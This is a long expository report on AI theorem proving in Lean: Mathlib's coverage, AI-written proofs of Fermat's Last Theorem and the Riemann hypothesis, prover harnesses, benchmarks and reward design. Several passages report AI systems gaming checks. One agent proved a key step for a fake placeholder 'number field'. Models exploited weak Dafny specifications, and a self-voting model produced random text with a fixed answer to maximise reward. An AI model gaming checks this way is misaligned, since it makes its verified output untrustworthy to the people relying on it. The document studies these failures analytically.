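The last part also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions that help to describe how prime numbers are distributed. After all this work, the hypothesis fits on one line. Slightly rearranged, it is:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The zeta function is undefined only at 1, where Mathlib gives it an arbitrary value, as it does for 2/0. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes this point. Loeffler's first announced version left the condition out. That version would have been trivially false if the value at 1 had been 0, but the value turned out to be about −0.98.

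Alex Kontorovich and a colleague had already stated an equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean in 2020. As a shortcut, they used a different series, which converges wherever the real part of s is positive. A prover could have attempted that version, but it would have had almost no theorems to work with.

Loeffler and Stoll also had to replace a definition that was correct but awkward. Mathlib could already build a series like the one above from a list of coefficients, but only if the list had a particular Lean type, and some of the most important lists in number theory had other types. Loeffler and Stoll first tried a type for lists that start at 1, but kept having to convert between types. They finally allowed any function from ℕ to the complex numbers and ignored its value at 0. On paper these definitions are practically the same, but an awkward one makes later proofs longer, and a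 prover is less likely to find a long proof.

### What Mathlib covers

Mathlib began in 2017. The first two rows below come from *2021*, the Lean community's review of that year, and the last comes from *Growing mathlib*, a talk by Rothgang, one of mathlib's developers.

| Date | Definitions | Theorems | Contributors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2020 | 15,437 | 44,038 | 132 |
| End of 2021 | 24,861 | 72,847 | 209 |
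| About October 2025 | 116,000 | 230,000 | 650 |

Lean generates many of these definitions and theorems automatically, so the counts overstate what people wrote. The number of theorems grew by about 65% in 2021 and by an average of about 35% a year after that. The number added per year still rose, from 29,000 in 2021 to about 41,000 a year afterward. Hales puts the 2026 total at nearly 300,000 theorems.

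The largest parts of Mathlib are in algebra, analysis, topology and category theory. The plans for Tau Ceti, an AI-written library that builds on Mathlib, suggest which areas Mathlib covers thinly or not at all. They include partial differential equations, reductive algebraic groups (central to modern number theory) and Floer homology (a tool for studying knots and three-dimensional spaces).

In the February 2026 post that started the forum thread *sloplib*, Kevin Buzzard wrote that AI was solving Erdős problems in Lean but couldn't solve problems in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields, "because we can't state them". Erdős problems need few definitions because they mostly concern whole numbers, graphs and points in the plane.

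Uneven coverage also limits what a prover trains on. When a problem uses a concept that Mathlib doesn't define, the translator can leave the problem out, produce code that doesn't compile, or add its own definition, which may be wrong. Filters remove much of the bad code, so the prover trains mostly on subjects that Mathlib covers well. AlphaProof, for example, did no plane geometry.

Benchmarks also favor problems that existing definitions can express. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* accepts problems whose statements rely mostly on Mathlib's definitions and need no more than about a page of extra setup. The limit is sensible because a long setup could contain mistakes. But a prover could solve every problem on the leaderboard and still be unable to start on a typical problem in the Langlands program.

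### Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard asked in a thread what would go wrong if AI wrote the missing theory. He expected proofs ten times longer than an expert's and many useless definitions, but perhaps also a complete proof of the main theorem. Joseph Myers thought the factor of ten might apply at every level, so that a theory with n layers would be 10ⁿ times too long. Anatole Dedecker doubted that AI could prove much without Mathlib's careful design, and expected it to have problems when it built on its own definitions.

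In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathlib already contained this statement, but not most of the theory behind Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Buzzard has led a project to formalise that proof since 2024, with five years of funding.

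The proof follows Wiles's strategy, which starts by assuming that the equation has a solution. One can use that solution to build an unusual elliptic curve (a type of cubic equation) called a Frey curve. Wiles's argument shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Ken Ribet's then produces a modular form of a type that doesn't exist, so the equation has no solution.

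The first attempts failed. Dozens of Claude agents made some early progress but lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform that Anthropic used next. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate (routine code written by a program), comes from these attempts.

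Anthropic then moved the agents to Prove2Me, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe as an open platform for formalising mathematics. Its main idea is to store each theorem's statement separately from its proof:

1. An agent posts a statement. Nobody can edit it afterwards, so other proofs can safely rely on it.
2. Another agent proves it, disproves it, or submits a "proof-sketch", a complete Lean proof that uses other posted statements as if someone had already proved them.
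3. Any unproved statement in the sketch becomes a new problem for any agent to work on.
4. When agents have proved all of these, the platform marks the original theorem as proved.

The agents could therefore use a shared map to see which theorems to attempt next, even after losing track of their earlier work. An agent could work on one lemma without compiling the proofs of the others. Each statement came with a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for an existing theorem before trying to prove it themselves.

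A posted statement can still be false, so other agents usually checked new ones before anyone tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that these checks caught several false statements early. Chen, Lu and colleagues describe another project in which an agent based a sketch on a statement that failed in a boundary case. A second agent disproved the statement, and the first posted a corrected version that completed that part of the proof.

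| Time | Progress on Fermat's Last Theorem |
| --- | --- |
| Day 1, August 7 | First steps of Wiles's modularity argument |
| Day 2 | About 2,100 theorems proved |
| Day 5 | The part of Barry Mazur's work that the proof needs |
| Day 6 | More than 10,000 theorems proved |
| Day 11, August 17 | Fermat's Last Theorem |

On the morning of day 5, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening.

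The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. It has 13 million lines (10.5 million without boilerplate), making it more than five times the size of Mathlib. It uses only the three standard axioms and passed both Comparator and nanoda. The agents wrote about six billion tokens. Humans sometimes suggested priorities, but wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean except the one-line goal. However, the agents adapted 106 files from earlier human projects, including Buzzard's.

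Anthropic credits the switch to Prove2Me for the success, but it did not publish a controlled comparison, and Tianyi Peng, who helped design the platform, works at Anthropic. Chen, Lu and colleagues also lack a controlled comparison for their smaller projects. In one, six agents formalised a textbook in 151,000 lines using about $400 of AI subscriptions. An earlier system used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 for a proof of similar length. The later project had both better models and a better platform, and they acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of the two.

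Dedecker's main worry did not come true, because the agents built many layers of theory on their own definitions. After seeing the proof, Buzzard concluded that AI-written formalisations are now robust enough to build on. The proof doesn't settle Myers's prediction, because there is no finished human version to compare it with.

### LeanMarathon and research papers

Mathematicians have spent three decades carefully explaining Wiles's proof, but a new paper may be terse or contain mistakes. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that formalises such papers. One AI agent breaks the paper into lemmas, another compares the main theorems with the paper, several prove the lemmas in parallel, and another repairs faulty statements.

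LeanMarathon formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. It used GPT-5.5 to prove 258 lemmas and theorems, at a total cost of about $1,070 in model usage. Harmonic's Aristotle failed on both papers after running for more than 24 hours on one and more than 40 on the other.

Much of the work went into theorems missing from Mathlib. One proof relied on the Dirichlet eta function being increasing. The paper justifies this in one sentence with a fact about probability distributions that Mathlib also lacked. LeanMarathon had to build the whole argument, adding a deeper lemma in each of five rounds. In another case, 62 lines of the paper became about 84 definitions and lemmas. LeanMarathon also found and repaired a real gap in one of the published proofs.

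LeanMarathon failed on OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which depends on a lot of algebraic number theory that Mathlib doesn't contain. Its rules didn't allow it to assume the missing theorems as axioms, so it defined a fake "number field", a record filled with placeholder values, and proved the key step for that instead. Lean and the system's automatic checks accepted the code. But later steps needed properties of real number fields that the fake one lacked, and the run got stuck.

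If the later steps had required less of the fake definition, it might have gone unnoticed. Missing definitions therefore increase the risk of wrong ones. Despite this failure, AI can supply missing number theory. The Fermat project supplied far more of it, with a stronger model and a detailed exposition to follow.

### Too much code to review

Anthropic says the Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. One reason is that it proves the major theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases it needs. A mathematician who needs Ribet's theorem for a different purpose may have to start again.

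AI-written proofs also tend to be repetitive. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib. An author who needs the same fact five times in a proof can prove it once and reuse it. Aryal calculated how much shorter such reuse could make each proof, and how much of that reduction its author had achieved.

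| | OpenAI's proofs | Mathlib |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the possible saving made | 31% | 73% |
| The same, for proofs without automatic tactics | 55% | 86% |
| Proofs that would be shorter without their intermediate claims | 40% | 13% |

The proofs are not worse in every way. Aryal found that they are longer mostly because they use automatic tactics more often.

Human reviewers would normally remove repetition before code enters Mathlib, but they are already the bottleneck. Rothgang counted 53 reviewers, of whom 26 could give final approval. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a backlog of about 300 proposed changes and a typical wait of two weeks. At Mathlib's recent pace of about 41,000 theorems a year, accepting the Fermat proof's theorems and lemmas would take nearly 14 years.

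AI could help with reviewing, but Xie and colleagues got poor results when they tested this. They took proposed changes that already compiled and asked AI systems which were ready for Mathlib. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, correctly judged 92% of the versions that reviewers had accepted but only 12% of those that reviewers had sent back or never accepted, because it approved almost everything. Newer models may do better.

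Other projects avoid Mathlib's review queue. In Tau Ceti, people write the plans, and AI systems write and review all the code, following published rules about reuse, generality and design. Tau Ceti won't submit any of it to Mathlib, though Mathlib's contributors may adapt it. Lean Pool's archive, *lean-pool*, contains 406 mostly independent projects with a total of 14.9 million lines of Lean. Lean Pool admits projects after automatic checks and an AI review. An archive preserves proofs, but its projects may define the same concept in incompatible ways.

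Whether a messy library matters depends on the goal. Buzzard pointed out in the thread that some terribly written papers prove great theorems, so a messy library might be good enough for an AI that only needs to prove more theorems. A prover can work with ten versions of a lemma if it can find the right one. But duplicates make searching harder, lengthen compile times, and add work when the library has to be updated for changes in Lean.

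### Choosing new definitions

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used concepts, such as modular forms, that mathematicians had already chosen over more than a century. AI can now translate much of known theory into Lean, so a missing definition is less of an obstacle when a textbook contains it. But Lean's kernel gives almost no guidance for inventing a useful concept, because it accepts definitions whether or not they are useful.

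Loeffler and Stoll's work shows what a reward for proofs would miss. To extend the zeta function, they needed only one symmetry, that of the theta function. They instead defined a general concept, a pair of functions f and g related by

```
f(1/x) = ε × x^k × g(x)
```

where ε and k are constants, and proved the theorem for every such pair that meets some technical conditions. The zeta function is one case, and they designed the concept to cover many functions that Mathlib did not yet include. A prover working only on the zeta function would have earned the same reward for the special case, with less effort.

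One possible measure of a good definition is how much it shortens other mathematics. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with numerals. Writing the number 999 using only the symbol 1 takes 999 symbols. Adding symbols for ten and a hundred reduces this to 27, nine of each symbol.

Aksenov and colleagues measured the same effect in Mathlib by repeatedly replacing every defined term with its definition until only Lean's basic symbols remained. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of definitions, while the length of what people wrote stays about the same. The longest item would expand to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. They propose using such measurements to steer AI toward promising mathematics, but leave this to future work. Their test also used a library whose concepts people had already selected. A system rewarded for compression could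 name any common phrase, such as "an even number greater than 2", without learning which concepts matter.

Researchers have tried related rewards in training. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* gave proofs extra reward for features such as using fewer tactics or more powerful ones, but this brought no clear improvement. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) trains a model to write proof plans at several levels of detail. A plan scores well if it helps the model find short proofs and each level is a compressed version of the next. The paper concedes that compression alone doesn't make a plan meaningful.

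Prove2Me gives contributors credit when other proofs import their statements, which comes closer to rewarding usefulness. But the credit arrives only after someone has built on the statement, and a new concept may take years to prove useful. A useless concept also makes proof search harder, because it gives a prover one more option to consider at every step. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes rewarding new abstractions as an open research problem.

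## General models compared with provers trained on Lean

Claude, which wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is a general model. AlphaProof and Seed-Prover were specialised provers, and their developers described how much they had trained in Lean. By late 2026, general models had beaten both on several benchmarks, so it is no longer clear how much of AI's ability to prove theorems comes from training with Lean.

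A system can use Lean for three separate purposes. During training, the result of Lean's check can serve as the reward. While a model works on a problem, Lean's error messages and remaining goals can show it what to fix. At the end, Lean can certify the finished proof.

| System | Reward during training | Feedback while solving | Final certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Yes | No | Yes |
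| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A general model in h1 | Not disclosed | Yes | Yes |

The argument that an AI can teach itself mathematics depends on the proof checker's reward, but the checker's feedback and certificates are useful even to a model that is never trained on them.

### How h1 works

Researchers at Meta built h1 to find out whether a general model needs elaborate guidance to prove theorems. Other teams had written software that tells a model when to plan, how to split a theorem and which agent should prove which lemma. h1 leaves those decisions to the model:

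1. The model receives a Lean file with an unproved theorem and edits it in small steps. After each edit, Lean reports any errors and the goals that remain.
2. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code.
3. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, SafeVerify checks it against the original statement. A disproof also counts where the task allows one.
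4. If SafeVerify rejects the file, another call to a language model summarises what Lean has confirmed, what failed and which lemmas looked useful. The prover continues from the current file with this summary in place of its long history.
5. The loop ends when SafeVerify accepts the file or the money runs out.

The model's parameters never change during this process, so h1 uses Lean only for feedback and certificates.

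Persistence mattered. The instructions tell the model to ignore whether a problem is open, and cite George Dantzig, who solved two unsolved problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. The summariser must leave out any claim that a problem is too hard, because the prover would treat it as fact. On six open Erdős problems, a single attempt with these detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, where each attempt was limited to $150. One successful attempt on another benchmark took 1,123 rounds of summarising.

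### What h1 achieved

*h1* compares its results with the best published by August 27, 2026. FATE-X contains 100 algebra problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond, and FormalQualBench contains 23 theorems at qualifying-exam level. FC100-solved is a random sample of 100 research conjectures from Formal Conjectures that already have solutions in ordinary language.

| Benchmark | Best single run of h1 | A prover trained on Lean |
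| --- | --- | --- |
| PutnamBench | 670 of 672 | Seed-Prover 1.5: 88% |
| FATE-X | 90 of 100 | Leanstral 1.5: 34 |
| FC100-solved | 78 of 100 | AlphaProof: 50 |
| FormalQualBench | 14 of 23 | – |
| 2026 IMO | 6 of 6 | – |

GPT-5.5 produced the PutnamBench score at an average cost of $9.17 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the others. With extra attempts at the last two problems, one of which had a corrected statement, h1 solved all 672 problems at $17.86 per problem. Aleph Prover, a more elaborate system, had also solved all 672, at about $74 per problem. The best systems can now be distinguished on PutnamBench only by cost.

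Cheaper models can also get strong results. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has published weights, solved 89% of PutnamBench in h1 for about $1.08 per problem. On FC100-solved, it matched AlphaProof's 50 with a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem.

The training data for a model may have included solutions to many of these problems. The Meta team reduced this risk in two tests by choosing models that predate the problems or their published solutions. GPT-5.2 solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for $565 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO for about $8 each. With the faster of two settings, it took 160 minutes in total. In 2024, AlphaProof took two to three days for each of the three problems it solved.

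Open problems avoid the difficulty more completely, since nobody has published a solution. h1 settled eight of the 236 it attempted. One concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N for which every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to N red or blue produces k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. h1 proved that W(k) grows faster than 2ᵏ, meaning that W(k)/2ᵏ eventually exceeds any bound. For another of the eight, h1 proved that nine ten-level quantum systems can be in a joint state in which any four of them, taken alone, look completely random.

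### Different software around the same model

A harness is the software around a model that provides its tools, manages its context and controls when it stops. The Meta team compared h1 with other harnesses using the same model.

| Other harness and test | Model | Other harness | h1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goedel-Architect, 672 PutnamBench problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 597 | 598 |
| AxProverBase, 100 PutnamBench problems | Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 69 |
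| Claude Code, 100 FATE-X problems | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 83 |
| MerLean, 23 FormalQualBench theorems | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 9 |

Goedel-Architect builds a network of lemmas and gives them to separate agents. It started from proofs in ordinary language, needed four attempts, and cost about a third more than h1's single attempt.

AxProverBase is a simple loop like h1, yet it solved far fewer problems on the same $20 budget. It rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 edits the existing file. In 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations, Lean stopped at an invalid library import before checking the mathematics. h1 avoids this error by loading all of Mathlib at the start.

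Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, improved from 63 to 73 when the researchers gave it h1's instructions and Lean tools. It still sometimes stopped too early or failed to respond to a rejection. On one problem it submitted the same file 170 times. h1 revised its file after each of 17 failed checks and solved that problem.

These differences are large for a model that was not trained further between tests. How a system delivers Lean's feedback can evidently matter as much as the choice of general model.

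h1's simplicity has costs too. With Claude Opus 4.7, MerLean proved a theorem in group theory by splitting it into 32 parts, while eleven attempts by h1 failed after a combined $6,000. GPT-5.6 Sol later proved the theorem in h1.

*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for structured search. The system keeps several plans for splitting each goal and works on the one with the lowest estimated cost to finish. Suppose one plan has two open lemmas with estimated costs of $0.20 and $0.30, and another has one lemma at $0.60. LEVER starts on the first plan, which totals $0.50. If a failed attempt raises the estimate for its first lemma to $0.45, the total rises to $0.75 and LEVER switches to the second plan.

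With DeepSeek V4 Flash and a limit of $3 per problem, LEVER solved 96.3% of 80 PutnamBench problems, while an agent that kept its work in one long conversation solved 80.0%. LEVER also cost a third less, mainly because each part of the search has a short context, so the model reprocesses less text. The comparison shows that a simple loop in one long conversation can be a poor use of a fixed budget. It doesn't show that structured search would beat h1, which shortens its context by summarising, because Jain and colleagues didn't test h1.

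None of these comparisons measures the value of training on Lean, because the same model, with the same training, is on both sides.

### AlphaProof Nexus and the OEIS conjectures

AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that resolved 9 of 353 Erdős statements, combines a general model with a trained prover. In the basic version that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe, several agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro independently revise proofs in response to the errors Lean reports. The full version keeps a shared collection of unfinished proofs. Other Gemini models rank these by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the agents are more likely to start their next revision from a higher-ranked proof. The agents can also pass a subgoal to AlphaProof, the trained prover.

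Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine successes belong to seven Erdős problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. For the other three, the successes covered a part or variant of the problem, or depended on how one reads the word "density".

The full system also resolved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI gave the same 492 to general models with only a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining budget. *OEIS Open* gives the results:

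| System | Conjectures resolved |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% |

Adamczewski rechecked Claude's 147 proofs and disproofs with Comparator, and 144 passed. Claude cost about $10 per resolved conjecture, roughly the same as AlphaProof Nexus. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came out two to three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so better models could explain much of their lead.

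The Meta team removed this difference by running h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on six of the Erdős problems. On the five that every system solved at least once, the results were:

| System | Average success rate | Average cost when successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic AlphaProof Nexus, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full AlphaProof Nexus, one attempt | 76% | $317 |

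The full AlphaProof Nexus did better on the sixth problem, number 125, solving it in half its attempts, while the basic version had only a 10% success rate even with ten attempts. All 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean timed out. The trained prover may have helped the full version, but that version also adds a ranking of unfinished proofs, so the result doesn't isolate AlphaProof's contribution.

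Most of the OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore built a harder test from 68 open Erdős conjectures that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

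Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the five is a conjecture Erdős made in 1931 about sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

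### A language model as the judge

The reward for a proof can also come from another model that grades it, instead of from Lean. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way to prove theorems in ordinary language. With this method, nobody has to translate the problems into Lean, and Mathlib doesn't have to contain the definitions. The difficulty is building a grader that the prover can't exploit.

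Mathematicians first marked a sample of AI-written proofs. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The judge, which Shao and colleagues call a verifier, learned to list the faults in a proof and predict its mark. Its reward depended on how close the prediction came:

```
score reward = 1 − |predicted mark − expert's mark|
```

A judge could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right mark, even if the faults it reported didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to decide whether the reported faults are real and justify the mark, and multiplied the judge's reward by this checker's score. The average quality of the judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks. However, the second checker produced those quality scores, and the judge had been trained to get high scores from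 it.

The prover then trained with GRPO, using the judge's mark as the main part of its reward. It also had to assess its own proof:

```
reward = 0.76 × proof's mark + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment
```

The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the prover's own mark is to the judge's and on whether the faults it lists are real. If the written assessment is otherwise perfect, the rewards are:

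| Judge's mark | Prover's own mark | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that admits failure therefore earns more than one that bluffs. It earns most by finding and repairing the faults before it finishes.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for the judge to detect. The researchers had the judge examine each new proof many times and had the second checker review every fault the judge reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults received the lowest mark given, and a proof with none received a 1. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to human experts or left them out of the training data. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human marking.

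DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the final proofs for both competitions. For the hardest problems, the system revised a pool of proofs until one proof passed all 64 of the system's own checks or 16 rounds were complete.

Repeated checking works only for faults that the judge has some chance of noticing. If each check has a 5% chance of catching a fault, and the checks are independent, a flawed proof passes all 64 checks about 4% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, the proof passes about 94% of the time, and training would then reward the fault and make it more common. Lean rejects every invalid step, unless Lean itself has a bug.

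DeepSeekMath-V2 is good evidence that a model can become a strong prover without a formal checker in its training loop. A general model with that ability could use Lean's error messages to turn its arguments into formal proofs.

### When a model votes on its own answers

Another approach needs fewer resources and no separate judge. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Answers that matched it earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0.

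At first this worked surprisingly well, roughly doubling the trained model's accuracy on problems outside its training set. With two of the three training sets, the model's best score matched that of a model trained with the true answers. On manageable problems, the majority answer is right often enough to be a useful signal.

On the third and largest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree.

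The vote can also reinforce wrong answers while the model is still attempting the problems. If the model answers 12 in 20 of 32 attempts and 15 in the rest, training pushes it toward 12 even when 15 is correct. Shafayat and colleagues could keep the early gains by stopping training at the peak, but they needed some problems with known answers to find it.

DeepSeekMath-V2's judge is harder to exploit because it was trained on experts' marks and has to identify specific faults. Lean is harder still to exploit, because a prover can't earn reward by getting it to accept a false statement. The comparison suggests that a model can learn from an imperfect signal for a while, but a long training loop needs correction from outside the model.

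### Undisclosed practice in Lean

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how much Lean training their general models received. The Meta researchers call most of these models black boxes and could not measure the effect of earlier exposure to the benchmarks on their results.

The companies may have trained their models extensively against Lean. The reward is easy to compute, and both Google DeepMind and DeepSeek had already built training programs for their specialised provers. If they did, h1's results would mean that a large model trained on Lean and much else beats a smaller model trained mainly on Lean. Alternatively, most of the ability could come from practice in programming and ordinary mathematics, with feedback from Lean making up for the models' limited knowledge of the language. The published scores fit both explanations.

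Some evidence shows that training on Lean still helps with a specific task, fitting new code into a large existing project. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) collected examples of how Lean code in research projects departs from the mathematical text it formalises, such as by strengthening an assumption or adding a lemma that is not in the text. Training on 3,431 tasks from 141 projects raised the share of complete proofs from 11% to 20% on tasks from 27 other projects. The share of statements that fully agreed with the project's own version rose from 30% to 39%. These gains are substantial, but the training examples came from people's projects, not from the model's own practice.

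In a direct test, researchers would give two copies of one general model the same amount of further training, one with rewards from Lean and the other with rewards from ordinary mathematics. They would then run both in h1 on new formal problems and test them on problems in ordinary language. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a leading model.

The closest evidence on transfer to ordinary reasoning comes from logic. *VeriLogic* (2026) trained three models to turn their reasoning about logic problems into steps that Lean could check. The models became more accurate on six benchmarks written in ordinary language. But logic problems are unusually easy to translate into Lean, and the training combined rewards for the whole response with feedback on individual steps. The result makes transfer to ordinary mathematics plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

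Evidence for the opposite direction is a little stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in h1 with low reasoning effort, solved 89 of 100 PutnamBench problems at an average of $20.63. With high effort, it solved 99 at $5.34 and compiled far fewer drafts, so thinking more before each edit cost much less than making more attempts in Lean. The experiment changed how long the model reasoned, not how it was trained, so it shows that reasoning helps with formal proofs but not which kind of training produced that reasoning.

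### From theorems to software

A program can also have a formal proof. The programmer writes a specification, such as "this function never reads memory outside its array", and a checker confirms that the code meets it for every possible input. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Few programs had such proofs, because they used to take years of expert work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, because a checker rejects invalid proofs, so the AI has to try again.

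Two companies' experience gives this some support. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could complete many complex proof steps independently but still needed a person to guide it. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, describes a finished project to check the mathematics of one of the company's systems. The check took one to two times as long as writing the paper about the system, and it revealed a bug.

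These projects use a checker for feedback and certificates. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used one as the reward when training models with GRPO to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the increase came from the models learning to exploit weak specifications.

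For example, suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. A proper specification would also require the output to contain the same items as the input. After Tan removed tasks with weak specifications like this one and let the models revise their work in response to the checker, the share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

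Misformalized theorems cause the same problem in mathematics, but the problem is worse in one respect for software. A mathematician can often check a formal theorem against a short sentence in a paper. Many programs have no complete description of what they should do, so someone has to decide that before writing the specification. Proofs about large existing programs are also still difficult for some systems, and Tan's preliminary results on tasks from a real cryptography library were weak.

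### Proofs and AI research

Verified software could speed up AI research in some ways. Training a large model depends on a lot of code, and a bug can waste an expensive run. An AI that writes such code with a proof that it meets its specification would save researchers time on testing and debugging. It could also practise on programming tasks without a person to grade them, provided the specifications were sound.

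A correct program can still implement a bad idea, and usually only an experiment reveals it. For example, h1's developers had no theorem to predict how often the prover should stop and summarise its work, so they ran the system to find out. On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 when it summarised after every turn, 72 when it summarised after every 10 turns and 60 when it waited for 200.

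Lean made that experiment easy to grade because SafeVerify counted the successes automatically. An AI could use the same count to test changes to its own harness, and the Meta researchers expect that models may eventually build their own harnesses. This would be a modest case of AI improving AI. It would work best for skills that can be tested cheaply and reliably, and a harness tuned to prove more theorems per dollar would not necessarily be better at choosing which experiments to run.

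## Proofs that are correct but not understood

In November 2026 Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person fully understood. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean, even longer than the Fermat proof. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code. Cutts (2026) estimates in *AI is turning math into a science* that reading the code at the speed of ordinary prose would take more than 13 working years, not counting time to think about it.

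The proof also settles the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same kind of claim about Dirichlet L-functions. It is a good test of premise 5, that proving formal statements is progress in mathematics, because the theorem is among the most important in mathematics and its proof explained less than almost any other when it first appeared.

### How Alpöge and Claude found it

The argument comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, one about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, as x² is zero twice over at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times over at each solution, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

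Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had a toy problem in which two very different ideas worked together, one of them new, and he guided Claude to the matching situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed replacing repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", which are constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, the chain has about √X links, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. Alpöge expected that detail alone to astonish other number theorists.

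The work took months of repeated attempts under expert guidance. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Lean's contribution to the search is less clear. Alpöge describes the discovery in terms of mathematical ideas and mentions Lean only for formalising the argument. An earlier attempt looks similar. Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude wrote a paper, which two Anthropic mathematicians validated, and also produced a formal proof.

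Lean may have contributed more than these accounts mention. A 250,000-page argument could contain thousands of mistakes, and Claude could have tested each lemma in Lean before building on it, as its agents did for Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is excellent evidence that Lean can certify a huge argument, but because Claude's training is undisclosed, it only weakly suggests that a model learned number theory from Lean's feedback.

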